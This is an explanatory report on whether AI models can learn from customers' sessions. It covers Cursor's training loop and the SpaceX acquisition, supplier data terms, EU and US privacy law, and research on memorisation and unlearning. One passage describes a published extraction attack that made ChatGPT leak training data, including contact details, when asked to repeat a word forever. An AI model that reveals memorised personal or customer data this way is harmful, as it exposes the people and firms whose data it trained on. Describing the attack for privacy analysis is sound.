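There is some evidence that learning from customers can improve a language model, but very little that the improvement then attracts more customers. The small gains that Cursor measured would matter if they accumulated over many updates, but its published figures don't show that they do. The GPT-4o episode shows that learning from users can also make a product worse.

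Cursor's annualised revenue grew from $1 billion to roughly $4 billion in the year before SpaceX bought it, according to AI Central's *Access Revoked*, a commentator's newsletter. Learning from customers probably explains only part of that growth. Cursor's five-hour loop trains only its own model, while Anthropic's Claude models powered a large share of Cursor's usage, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout* reports. Cursor's own model also drew much of its capability from another developer's work. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*.

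Search engines provide better evidence that learning from use can work. Hagiu and Wright cite research that found search results improve with more data on previous searches, and that personal information is particularly valuable. But a search engine gets a quick and fairly clear signal from what people click, while an agent's mistakes may take weeks to appear.

Many of the confident claims come from people with something to sell. In his talk for Sequoia Capital, Karanam promised "systems that compound with use", which is what Trajectory offers its customers, but he presented no figures to show that they compound.

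### Why developers may build the loop anyway

A developer can doubt that the flywheel will work and still be afraid to leave it to a rival. In Hagiu and Wright's model, a supplier that wins a customer learns from that customer and denies its competitor the same lessons, so both suppliers may sell below cost for a while. A developer that waits will lose customers if the flywheel works, while one that moves early will waste some training runs if it doesn't. A company that thinks the chance of success is only one in five might therefore reasonably build it.

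Patel gives another reason in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He regards the computing power that serves users as a wasted opportunity and estimates that it makes up 30 to 50 percent of the total. He gives no source, so the figure is better treated as a guess. The word "waste" is also misleading, since customers pay for the answers those chips produce, and training on the sessions would need further computing. A developer could save on generating practice attempts, because a customer's session supplies one that the customer has already paid for. But a session usually supplies only one attempt at each task, while many training methods compare several.

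Developers are meanwhile paying people to learn things about customers' work that their models can't. OpenAI has set up a subsidiary, the Deployment Company, with $4 billion in backing, to place engineers in customers' businesses and build AI systems around the customers' work. In 2026, press reports described a similar Anthropic venture worth $1.5 billion, with Blackstone, Goldman Sachs and Hellman & Friedman as partners. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that jobs helping customers adopt AI rose over a year from 5 to 11 percent of open roles at Anthropic and from 11 to 17 percent at OpenAI. An advertised role may lead to one hire, ten or none, so these figures are a better guide to the companies' priorities than to their staff numbers.

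Denain and Hutcheson infer that customers are struggling to use the products fully. That fits Patel's argument about the lack of learning on the job, but customers would also need help if the main obstacle were old software or missing permissions. An embedded engineer can find out which refunds need a manager's approval and add that to the agent's instructions the same day. Such projects also produce realistic tasks, grading standards and records of expert decisions, which are all useful for training. The contract determines who owns these materials, but a customer that checks it only for a commitment not to train on its data may overlook them.

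A model's developer may also see less of how the model is used than the company whose application runs it. When a programmer works in Cursor with another company's model, Cursor can observe whether she keeps the code, undoes it or asks again. The model's developer receives the requests but may never learn what the programmer did with the answer. The developer can get this information by offering its own product, as Anthropic does with Claude Code and OpenAI does with Codex, or by buying the application.

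### The dispute over Cursor

SpaceX merged with Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026. In April, it agreed with Cursor to combine Cursor's product with its own computing power. The agreement gave SpaceX the option of buying Cursor for $60 billion or paying a $10 billion fee, according to The Free Press Journal. SpaceX chose to buy in June, and Fortune (2026) described the goal as a coding agent that could compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google.

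The price was about 15 times Cursor's annualised revenue. It covered the staff, the brand and a large group of paying programmers as well as the usage data, so the value of the data can't be inferred from it. SpaceX lacked a popular coding product and would have needed one even if models learned nothing from their users.

SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide future ones. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI explained that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. It said that X, another Musk company, had broken a contract, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The admission concerned distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. The Cursor contract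 allowed OpenAI to cancel after a change of owner.

Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, replied that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure" and that OpenAI's models served only about 5 percent of user traffic, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Anthropic promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. The analyst firm IDC concluded in its commentary *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that access to models had become a "competitive instrument".

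The cutoff never took effect. OpenAI extended access on 12 November, and SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the product and adds the GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said the agreement contains stronger protections for the use of its models and their outputs, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The companies disclosed no financial terms, and OpenAI has not explained the reversal. Clubic repeats TechCrunch's guess that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock-market listing.

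Because of the protection for outputs, an application company can hold millions of sessions without having the right to learn from all of them. A coding session contains both the programmer's reactions and the code she was reacting to. If an OpenAI model wrote that code, training Composer on it could amount to distillation. An application company can also lose access to a supplier's models. In June 2025, Anthropic restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. Cursor was less exposed because it offered several suppliers' models and had one of its own.

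### What limits the advantage

With most data, each addition is less useful than the last. Hagiu and Wright give the example of smart thermostats, which learn a household's preferences so quickly that Nest, the first producer, soon faced strong competitors. The retailer's agent may be similar, because if it can learn the returns policy in a week, a rival's agent can too. The advantage lasts longer when rare cases matter, as in self-driving, where the last fraction of a percent of accuracy determines whether people can use the product. It could also last longer for legal or medical agents.

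Rivals may also find a substitute for the data. Speech-recognition programs once had to learn each user's voice, and the leading product, Dragon, improved as its owner talked to it. Dragon's advantage shrank when systems trained on large existing collections of speech could understand new speakers with little or no training on their voices. Better general models could similarly reduce the advantage of an agent that has spent a year learning one company's habits, at least for habits that are common elsewhere.

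Some customers prefer to keep what is learned from their work for themselves. In June 2026, the hedge fund Bridgewater tested leading models on six document-analysis tasks that its investors consider trivial. The models scored around 50 percent, and less than 80 percent with instructions from Bridgewater's experts. An open-weight Chinese model that the firm had trained on its experts' examples scored 84.7 percent, at about one-fourteenth of the running cost. This was one firm's test of its own system, but it indicates that the customer can be the one who gains from learning. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has also urged companies to own AI built on their internal data, though Microsoft sells the services they would use to do so.

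A supplier can't withdraw a model once its weights are open, but a company that uses the model still faces other outside risks. UA.News, citing CNBC, reports that Cursor told two congressional committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models. A company that had trained adapters on such a model would have to train new ones for its replacement.

Suppliers' own release schedules can have the same effect. OpenAI set 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-5, about 16 months after its release. Fine-tuned versions stop working on the same day, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). With the invented numbers above, an adapter would have delivered 93 percent of its possible gain by the shutdown, and would then lose all of it. The shutdown is a good time for the retailer to invite offers from rivals, since every supplier has to train a new adapter.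 The present supplier keeps its lead only if it has saved the training examples and the retailer has no copy to give to rivals.

#### Whether EU switching rules reach learned weights

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of cloud services the right to switch providers. As adopted in 2023, it limits the notice period to two months and normally requires the provider to complete the move within a further 30 days. From 12 January 2027, it bars most providers from charging for switching. The provider must hand over the customer's "exportable data", which covers inputs, outputs and related metadata that the customer's use of the service generated or helped to generate. This excludes material that the provider or a third party protects as intellectual property or a trade secret.

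The definition does not mention model weights, so their status depends on interpretation. If a hosted agent counts as a cloud service under the Act, the retailer has a strong claim to its conversations and corrections, and probably to the notes the agent wrote from them. Weights that serve every customer almost certainly remain with the supplier. A customer-specific adapter is harder to classify. The retailer's use helped produce it, but the supplier can argue that it contains trade secrets, and it would be useless without the base model.

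The Act also lets a customer take digital assets that it has a right to use independently of its contract with the supplier, so an agreement that gives the retailer ownership of its adapter would strengthen its case for taking the adapter. Services built mainly for one customer are exempt from some duties, including the ban on switching charges. The European Commission proposed further exceptions for custom-made services in November 2025, so a customer should check the current text before relying on these rules.

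Hagiu and Wright warn that forcing an incumbent to share its data can hurt customers, because a rival that expects to receive the data later has less reason to offer low prices now. The Data Act's switching rules should reduce this problem, since a rival gets a retailer's records only after persuading that retailer to switch. If those records restore 70 percent of what the old agent had learned, the advantage the rival needs at month 18 falls from $2,851 a month to $855.

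## Deciding which customer data a model may lawfully learn from

The EU's Data Act can help the furniture retailer carry its records to a new supplier, but it gives neither supplier permission to train a model on them. That depends on the contract, on data protection law and, in some professions, on a duty of confidentiality. A supplier can work through the matter with five questions:

1. Whose data does the session contain?
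2. What has the supplier promised, and to whom?
3. Does the supplier act on the customer's behalf or for its own purposes?
4. What legal basis covers the training?
5. Can the supplier remove the data later?

### Whose data, and whose promise

In Monday's conversation about the damaged sofa, the shopper gave her name, her address and perhaps a photo of her living room. These are personal data, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The manager's correction is mostly business information, which the retailer may want to keep from competitors. The retailer can choose to share its own secrets in return for a better agent, but it can't waive the shopper's rights on her behalf.

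Several contracts may also apply. Suppose the retailer rents its agent from a start-up that runs it on Claude. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic "may not train models on Customer Content", but the customer here is the start-up. The start-up could still train a model of its own on the retailer's sessions, as long as its contract with the retailer allows this and the model doesn't compete with Anthropic's. It could also waive Anthropic's promise by switching on a "Development Partner" setting, which under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* lets Anthropic train on whatever the start-up submits. The retailer therefore needs its own no-training commitment from the start-up, including a ban on such settings.

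### What the suppliers' terms allow

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can train on consumers' chats unless a setting prevents it, but they do not train on business customers' data unless the customer agrees.

For consumers, the main pages are OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and the Gemini Apps privacy page, where Google (2026) explains its Keep Activity setting. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) cover retention. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, a third-party summary, Google's default retention period is 18 months.

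For businesses, Anthropic publishes a separate page on training, and its *How long do you store my organization's data?* covers retention. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* extends the company's commitment to ChatGPT for Healthcare. Google made a similar promise for its Workspace office software in an April 2025 version of its terms.

| Product | Does the supplier train on it? | How long it keeps the data | Main exceptions |
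|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumer | Yes, until the user opts out | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Rating an answer can release the whole conversation, even after an opt-out |
| OpenAI, business | No | Depends on the contract | The customer opts in |
| Anthropic, consumer | If the training setting is on | Up to 5 years with training on; otherwise up to 30 days after deletion | Ratings; chats flagged for safety review |
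| Anthropic, business | No | 30 days for the API, with exceptions | Ratings; the customer opts in |
| Google, Gemini Apps | If Keep Activity is on | 18 months by default; up to 3 years for chats that human reviewers have seen | Google may still turn chats into anonymised data to improve its services |
| Google, Workspace | No | Up to 18 months in the Gemini app | None in the April 2025 terms for chats and uploaded files |

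The exception for ratings is easy to trigger by accident. If the retailer's manager presses thumbs-down on one answer, Anthropic may store the entire conversation for up to five years and train on it, after removing the link to the user and the customer. Companies on Anthropic's Team or Enterprise plans can disable the rating buttons. OpenAI's opt-out keeps new conversations out of training, but not earlier ones. Its coding agent, Codex, has a separate control for training on "full environments", which the ordinary ChatGPT setting doesn't change.

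Another gap arises when employees use personal accounts for work. Anthropic applies its consumer terms to Claude Code when a programmer signs in with a Free, Pro or Max plan. Some of an employer's code may therefore enter training through an employee's own subscription, even if the employer has a strong business contract.

### How Anthropic's consumer commitment changed

In *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, its June 2024 launch announcement for that model, Anthropic promised not to train its generative models on users' data "unless a user gives us explicit permission to do so". Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted the passage on launch day with another sentence, which said that Anthropic had not yet used such data for this purpose. The current version of the announcement does not include that sentence.

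Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (28 August 2025) asked consumers to choose whether to allow training on their data, and required them to decide in order to keep using Claude. The deadline was originally 28 September, but the announcement now gives 8 October. For those who allowed training, Anthropic extended data retention from 30 days to five years. It argued that the data would improve its safety systems and make future models better at coding and reasoning.

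The pop-up for existing users had a large "Accept" button and, in smaller print, a training switch already set to "On", according to TechYes' *Anthropic user data consumers ai models training privacy*. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described this as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Anthropic describes it as a choice that users control. Both descriptions are accurate, but users who pressed "Accept" without noticing the switch had not given explicit permission in any ordinary sense, so Anthropic abandoned its 2024 promise to them.

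Anthropic limited the change to new or resumed chats, which is better than applying it to its whole archive. However, the material it may use includes "the entire related conversation", so a user who added one message to a chat from 2024 appears to have made the whole chat available.

The change didn't apply to business customers, but Anthropic can amend its commercial terms too, with 30 days' notice and not retroactively. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) began keeping prompts and outputs from its Mythos-class models for 30 days on every platform. Its terms for these "Covered Models" override earlier promises not to retain any data. Anthropic kept the data for safety monitoring, and the new terms gave it no right to train on them. But the terms do show that Anthropic will set aside a data commitment when it thinks a model's capabilities require it. A customer who wants a no-training commitment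 to last should negotiate a fixed term and the right to leave if the supplier changes the commitment.

### The supplier's role and legal basis in Europe

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) makes the business customer the controller and Anthropic its processor. Anthropic may process the customer's personal data only to provide or maintain the service and, with limited exceptions, may not combine it with data from others.

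This arrangement suits a customer-specific update, because a supplier that builds an adapter for the retailer's own use, at the retailer's request, is still following the retailer's instructions. A shared update serves the supplier's own purpose of improving the product for everyone. A processor that chooses its own purpose becomes a controller for that processing, with its own duties to the shopper, whom it has probably never dealt with directly.

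The next requirement is purpose limitation, which means a company must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not reuse it in ways incompatible with them. Compatibility depends on how closely the purposes are linked, the company's relationship with the person, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences of reuse and the safeguards. The shopper supplied her address so that someone could collect a sofa. Using the conversation to correct the same retailer's agent is fairly close to that purpose, but using it to train an agent that a thousand other companies rent is much further from it, and her address adds nothing useful to the training.

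The supplier also needs a legal basis. Consent is one, but under the GDPR a switch already set to "On" does not count as consent. OpenAI instead relies on legitimate interests when it trains on consumers' content in Europe. To use this basis, a company must have a lawful interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and people's interests and rights must not override it. People may also object to the processing.

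A German court accepted a version of this argument in May 2025, when it refused a consumer group's request to stop Meta from training on public posts by adult users. The decision was preliminary, and it concerned public posts, for which people expect less privacy than for private chats. Health data, political opinions and other "special categories", all common in consumer chats, need a further legal condition, such as explicit consent.

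In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, accepted that legitimate interests can be a lawful basis for AI training but required a case-by-case assessment. It suggested safeguards, including a reasonable delay between collecting data and training on it, so that people have time to object. A supplier that trains on personal data within five hours, as Cursor's loop could, gives them almost no time to do so. A monthly update with a two-week delay would be easier to defend, even if it trained on the same sessions.

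#### When the model itself is personal data

A right to erasure is simple to apply to a database, but whether it also applies to a trained model depends on whether the model contains personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models don't store personal data, because their weights hold fragments of words and statistical relations between them. Five months later, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) declined to adopt this as a general rule. In its view, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract the data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, even by accident. The assessment has to consider every means someone is reasonably likely to use.

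This test applies to a particular set of weights, and changing them can change the result. A supplier that released a checkpoint every five hours would therefore have about 1,750 models a year to assess. If the supplier trained a model unlawfully, an authority could order it to erase part of the training data or, in a serious case, the model. If the supplier truly anonymised the model after training, the original breach would not by itself make later use of the model unlawful.

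Suppliers' promises to delete customer data mostly don't cover model weights. When a Claude user deletes a chat or turns training off, Anthropic leaves the chat out of future training, but the data remains in training runs already under way and in finished models. Under its European policy, OpenAI can keep content that it has already de-identified and separated from the user's account. Separating a chat from an account does not necessarily make the chat anonymous, because a long description of someone's divorce in a small town can identify them without a name.

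In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to state that legitimate interests can cover the development and operation of AI. Individuals would get an unconditional right to object, and a limited exemption would cover special-category data that remains in a training set despite efforts to avoid it. The Commission also proposed a narrower definition of personal data, which the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor urged legislators to reject in February 2026. The European Parliament and the Council must agree to the amendments, and the existing test applies until an adopted text takes effect. The Commission's version would keep the balancing test and would not release a supplier from a contract.

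### Promises and professional secrets in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead acts against unfair or deceptive business practices, which include breaking a privacy promise. In January 2024, it warned companies selling access to AI models that this applies to promises about customers' data. A month later, it warned that quietly rewriting terms to allow AI training on data already collected could also be unlawful. The FTC enforced the same principle in 2004, when it took action against an educational company, Gateway Learning, for applying a looser privacy policy to data gathered under a stricter one.

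By this standard, Anthropic's 2025 change was safer than a silent edit. Anthropic notified users, asked them to choose, and excluded old chats that they did not resume. The weakest point is that the switch allowing training was preset to on. AiNews' *Anthropic privacy update* notes that it is unclear how actively the FTC now enforces its warnings.

The FTC can also order a company to delete a model. In a 2021 settlement, it required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models built with users' photos. In 2022, it required the company behind a weight-loss app for children to destroy any algorithms derived from data it had collected illegally. Both cases involved much smaller systems than a frontier model. For a system that learns continually, the effect of such an order depends on how the supplier organised its updates. If the supplier updates shared weights daily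 and discovers on day 100 that the batch from day 10 was unlawful, it can restore the day 9 weights and lose 91 updates, or restore them and repeat the later updates without the bad batch. If the data had gone into one customer's adapter, the supplier could delete that adapter.

Under HIPAA, the federal law on health information, a supplier that handles patient records for a hospital needs an agreement with the hospital and may use the records only as the agreement and the law permit. De-identified records fall outside these limits, but the supplier needs the hospital's permission to create them for its own purposes. To de-identify the records, it must either remove 18 kinds of identifier or have an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small.

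Lawyers' duty of confidentiality covers much more than personal data. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association advised that lawyers need a client's informed consent before putting information about the client's case into a self-learning AI tool, and that a general clause in the engagement letter is not enough. The association saw a risk even when only one firm uses the tool, because the tool could reveal one client's information to a lawyer working for another.

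### Why weights are harder to clean than notes

A supplier that stores notes about a shopper can delete them and show a regulator the log of the deletion. If the supplier has instead trained a model's weights on her data, the weights contain no separate entry to delete, but the model may still reproduce the data. Researchers call this memorisation.

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues extracted training data from ChatGPT by asking it to repeat a single word forever. It sometimes stopped repeating the word and printed text from its training data, including people's contact details. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200. ChatGPT gave little sign of this problem in ordinary use, so a supplier can't establish that a model is anonymous by asking it a few direct questions.

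Models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) that models generated a passage seen ten times in training about 1,000 times as often as one seen once. Business sessions are repetitive, since the same contract template or patient history may appear in every conversation about a case. Removing duplicates helps, but a lesson repeated in different words is harder to detect, and lessons are often worth learning because they recur.

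When several customers use the same model weights, the model can memorise one customer's information and reveal it to another. One retailer might ask for a typical discount schedule and get another retailer's confidential prices. This can happen without anyone attacking the system, and the retailers may not notice.

Removing customer data's influence from a model after training is called unlearning. The dependable method is to retrain from a checkpoint saved before the model learned from the data. Methods that need less computation adjust the existing weights until the model stops giving the unwanted answers, but the information may still be in the weights. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024). Methods designed to preserve the model's general usefulness left about 21 percent of the knowledge they were meant to remove. When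 the researchers stored the weights at 4-bit precision, a common way to save memory, that figure rose to 83 percent.

Deeb and Roger took a different approach in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They retrained unlearned models on some of the removed facts, then tested them on other removed facts that couldn't be inferred from the first set. The models recovered 88 percent of their original accuracy. The retraining was a deliberate attack, but a continual learner also keeps training after every deletion. New sessions from the same business could resemble the deleted ones closely enough to have a similar effect, so a supplier would have to repeat its deletion tests after later updates.

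These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and the percentages will differ for newer models and better methods. Proving that information has been deleted will probably remain difficult even then. Testers can show that information remains by extracting it, but if they fail, they may only have used the wrong method.

### Three cases

A European hospital might want to train an adapter on patients' health data so that it drafts discharge letters in the hospital's own style. Anthropic's terms allow fine-tuning, where it offers the service, if the training is solely for the customer's use. But its standard data addendum lists "None" under special categories of personal data, which include health data, so the hospital should agree a different schedule before sending any records. The supplier can remain a processor. The hospital needs a legal basis and must meet a condition for processing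 health data under EU and national law. Both requirements are easier to meet for improving its own care than for developing a product.

If a patient's data must be removed, the supplier can retrain the adapter without it. The contract should name the adapter, because Anthropic's duty to delete "Customer Data" when a contract ends covers information submitted through the service, while an adapter is made from that information. The adapter can also leak data inside the hospital, if a receptionist's questions draw out details from psychiatric notes that she isn't allowed to open. Training on de-identified letters would reduce this risk and still teach the style. Drug guidance should stay in documents that the agent looks up. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) point out in *RADE* that a perfectly private model can still be dangerous if its evidence is out of date. With these conditions, the adapter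 is probably lawful.

The second case is a shared update trained on chats from consumers who opted in. The contract permits training, and the developer is a controller, but users also write about other people. A woman who asks for advice about her brother's addiction can agree to the use of her own words, but she can't consent for him. The developer may be able to rely on legitimate interests for ordinary details about him, but that isn't enough for health data such as his addiction, so it has to filter that data out. If 2 percent of a million chats contain a third person's health details and the filter catches 95 percent of them, a thousand such chats remain. The developer can make a reasonable case for a periodic update with strong filters, a delay for objections and extraction tests before release. An update that reached every user within minutes would leave no time for objections or extraction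 tests.

In the third case, a company that makes legal software wants to improve its shared model with sessions from 200 law firms. The sessions contain clients' secrets and personal data about opponents and witnesses. A standard no-training commitment rules this out at the second question. If the firms agree to waive it, their American lawyers still need informed consent from each client, and the software company becomes a controller for the European data. If one client later withdraws consent, the company could have to rebuild weights that all 200 firms use. The company probably may not train on the sessions unless it uses only matters whose clients have specifically agreed. A separate adapter for each firm is easier to justify but can still leak information between that firm's clients, so the details of a case are safest in a memory store that only the people working on that case can open.

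### Whether a supplier can learn without training on customer data

The legal-software company might say that it doesn't need to train on the sessions. In the talk published by Sequoia Capital, a questioner asked Karanam of Trajectory, whose business depends on solving this problem, about it. He described sampling statistical patterns from customers' data, generating artificial examples, and comparing the two sets to check that the artificial one is realistic. The model trains only on the artificial examples. He gave no figures on how well this protects customers.

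Methods of learning from customer data can put very different amounts of it into a model. If an engineer notices that an agent fails to open a certain file type for many customers and writes practice tasks with new files, almost nothing about any customer enters the weights. If the supplier uses customers' sessions to choose the best of 16 finished checkpoints, the choice can convey at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information about those sessions. Training on artificial conversations can convey far more, since a generator that has read a retailer's sessions may reproduce its discount schedule under another company's name. Self-distillation can convey even more, because its purpose is to move a customer's correction into the weights, even though the student model never reads the correction.

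Differential privacy offers a stricter standard. A training method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

With ε = 1, one record can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely. With ε = 8, the limit is nearly 3,000 times, which guarantees little. What counts as a record matters as much as ε. If a method protects each conversation at ε = 0.1 and the retailer contributes 1,000 conversations, the guarantee for the retailer as a whole is only ε = 100, which is effectively no guarantee, so a supplier could truthfully advertise differential privacy and still reveal the retailer's returns policy.

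The distinction is also weaker in contract and law than it sounds. Even if artificial examples aren't "Customer Content", the supplier has to use customer content to make them. Anthropic's commercial terms treat that content as confidential and allow its use only for performing the agreement or exercising rights under it. The GDPR likewise applies to anonymizing personal data. A customer should therefore ask for a ban on using its data to develop models for others, with any exceptions listed, since a ban on "training" alone could still permit most of these methods. It can also plant an invented returns code in several sessions and ask later versions of the model about it. If the code appears in an account with no access to the retailer's notes, information from those sessions has spread beyond the retailer's account. Failure to produce the code is much weaker evidence that nothing has spread.

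### Which forms of learning the rules favour

Written memory is the easiest to defend, since the customer can control who reads it and what stays in it. Abbas and colleagues similarly argue that not every need for learning should be met by changing the weights, and they treat limits on the exposure of private data as constraints that better performance can't override. Customer-specific adapters are the next easiest to defend. Periodic shared updates are workable for consumer data, and live shared updates are the hardest to reconcile with objections, deletion and testing.

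These incentives work against the lessons Patel values most, which come from inside customers' organisations. No-training commitments are strongest there, while developers have the freest access to consumer chats. A developer can try to buy permission to train on organisations' data. OpenAI already lets businesses opt in to sharing feedback, evaluations, fine-tuning data or API traffic, and a developer could offer a discount in return. The furniture retailer might share its returns policy in exchange for a 10 percent discount. It would still have to remove the shopper's name and address first, or find a legal basis for passing them on.

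## Weighing developers' plans and forecasts of arrival

The furniture retailer may want to know when its supplier will be able to learn from its returns policy before it shares the policy in exchange for a discount. Developers have said a good deal about this, but people often quote their plans, predictions and research results interchangeably. A company that says it is working on continual learning has stated a plan, a researcher who expects a solution next year has made a prediction, and a paper showing that a model forgot less in a test reports a research result. None of these commits anyone to releasing a product.

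### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that "some evidence" suggested continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems", as Transformer reported. He gave no date and did not describe the evidence.

He was more specific in an interview with Patel, which Fortune (2026) dates to Friday 13 February. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast transcript, he said that Anthropic was working on a single model that learns on the job, and he predicted a "good chance" of solving the problem within a year or two. He also argued that success might not matter much, because he thinks broad training combined with in-context learning may be enough to produce what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and is certainly enough for trillions of dollars in revenue. He said a million tokens of context can hold what would take a person days or weeks to read.

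The only method Amodei described for continual learning itself was lengthening the context, which he considers an engineering problem. Anthropic could therefore "solve" continual learning in his sense by early 2028 with a model whose weights never change.

Amodei supported his view with the example of programming. He said customers rarely complain that Claude Code lacks a year's experience at their company, because it can read the code. Patel replied that code is an unusually complete written record, which most jobs lack. Amodei answered that in programming, at least, reading had replaced months of learning. His example doesn't show how a model would acquire a video editor's sense of what an audience likes.

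In the same month, Amodei told the columnist Ross Douthat that he doubted continual learning was necessary, although he has also said his company is building it. He suggested that leaving it out might be one way to keep AI systems safe, and a limit that countries could agree on.

The best-known prediction from Anthropic came from Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, who said in December 2025 that continual learning would "probably" get solved in a satisfying way in 2026. gu-log's blog post *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026) places the remark on the No Priors podcast. Some retellings omit the "probably". Douglas was giving his own opinion, and he did not define "satisfying".

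### Google

Google has published the most research on the subject without promising a product. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) announced a design with fast and slow blocks on 7 November 2025. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026) followed in June 2026 with a method for moving lessons from the fast blocks to the slow ones. Google Research (2026) presented the method to a wider audience on 27 October as "the sleep framework".

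Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* explains how it works:

1. While "awake", the model handles requests and keeps new information in short-term memory components that change quickly.
2. While "asleep", it takes no input. It activates small blocks of unused weights and trains them to reproduce what the short-term memory held.
3. It clears the temporary memory so that it can use the space again.
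4. It generates practice examples by combining parts of the network that specialise in different subjects, filters them, and trains on the ones that remain.

Google calls the fourth step dreaming, but it doesn't resemble Anthropic's tidying of notes or Patel's simulated workplace. In the experiments, the model learned new languages one after another with almost no loss of the earlier ones. It also learned facts from documents better than a model trained by supervised fine-tuning.

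The tests used open models with 1.7 billion and 8 billion weights, which learned from documents rather than users' conversations. Google did not publish how much computing a sleep cycle requires, and no outside group has repeated the results. Search Engine Journal nevertheless expects Google to use parts of the design eventually, as it has with earlier research. It reasonably suggests that the framework remains only a research direction if no Google model announcement within about 18 months (by around spring 2028) mentions continual learning in a product or updates between releases.

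### OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence

OpenAI's leaders do not appear to have given a date for continual learning. The Information reported that many AI researchers have ideas for models that learn continually, in an article about people at OpenAI and elsewhere who want to change how developers train models, but researchers' interest does not establish that the company plans to build one. According to PaperAgent's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI Are Adding ‘Dreaming’ to Their LLMs*, OpenAI has introduced a memory feature that is also called dreaming. What OpenAI has shown publicly is therefore closer to written memory than to a model that retrains itself.

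Ilya Sutskever has described the most radical plan, in which a system would gain most of its professional skill after release. He told Patel in November 2025 that he imagined releasing something like a brilliant and eager student, which would learn to be a programmer or a doctor by doing the work, with a period of trial and error during deployment. He guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

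### What the companies were hiring for

Job advertisements offer an indirect check on these statements. Denain and Hutcheson collected the ads they analyzed in early March 2026. They did not discuss continual learning, but they found that Anthropic was recruiting for one team that builds training environments and another that builds "ultra-realistic" settings for long tasks. OpenAI was recruiting researchers to work on simulators, synthetic feedback and models that learn by playing against themselves. Research made up only 12 percent of open roles at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up 31 and 28 percent.

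These figures suggest that both companies expected to go on teaching skills before release. They are weak evidence about whether continual learning is close, since a small team could be working on it without publicizing it. A commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast site argues that practice in enough varied environments could teach a model how to learn, and proposes checking whether models trained in more of them pick up unfamiliar tasks faster after release. If they do, the spending on environments that Patel treats as a sign that continual learning is far off would be helping to bring it about.

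### Forecasts from outside the companies

In June 2025, Patel gave 2032 as his median date for AI that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. His example was an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences and audience as well as a human editor would. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he wrote that developers would probably release something in 2026 "which they call continual learning", and that it would be real progress. He thought human-level learning might take another 5 to 10 years. He compared this with in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and developers are still improving. He also expected rivals to copy the first success quickly, so that no company would dominate the market.

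In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, a leading developer updates its model's weights every day by early 2027. Later that year, AI systems that do research discover a more efficient way to learn. Kokotajlo put the chance of Patel's human-level event at 50 percent by the end of 2028. One comment on Patel's December essay supports such early dates by arguing that, if the problem needs another 5 to 15 years at the present pace, automated research might shorten that to 1 to 3. Patel finds it implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build it. The disagreement is about whether AI research needs that ability, or whether very good programming and many experiments are enough.

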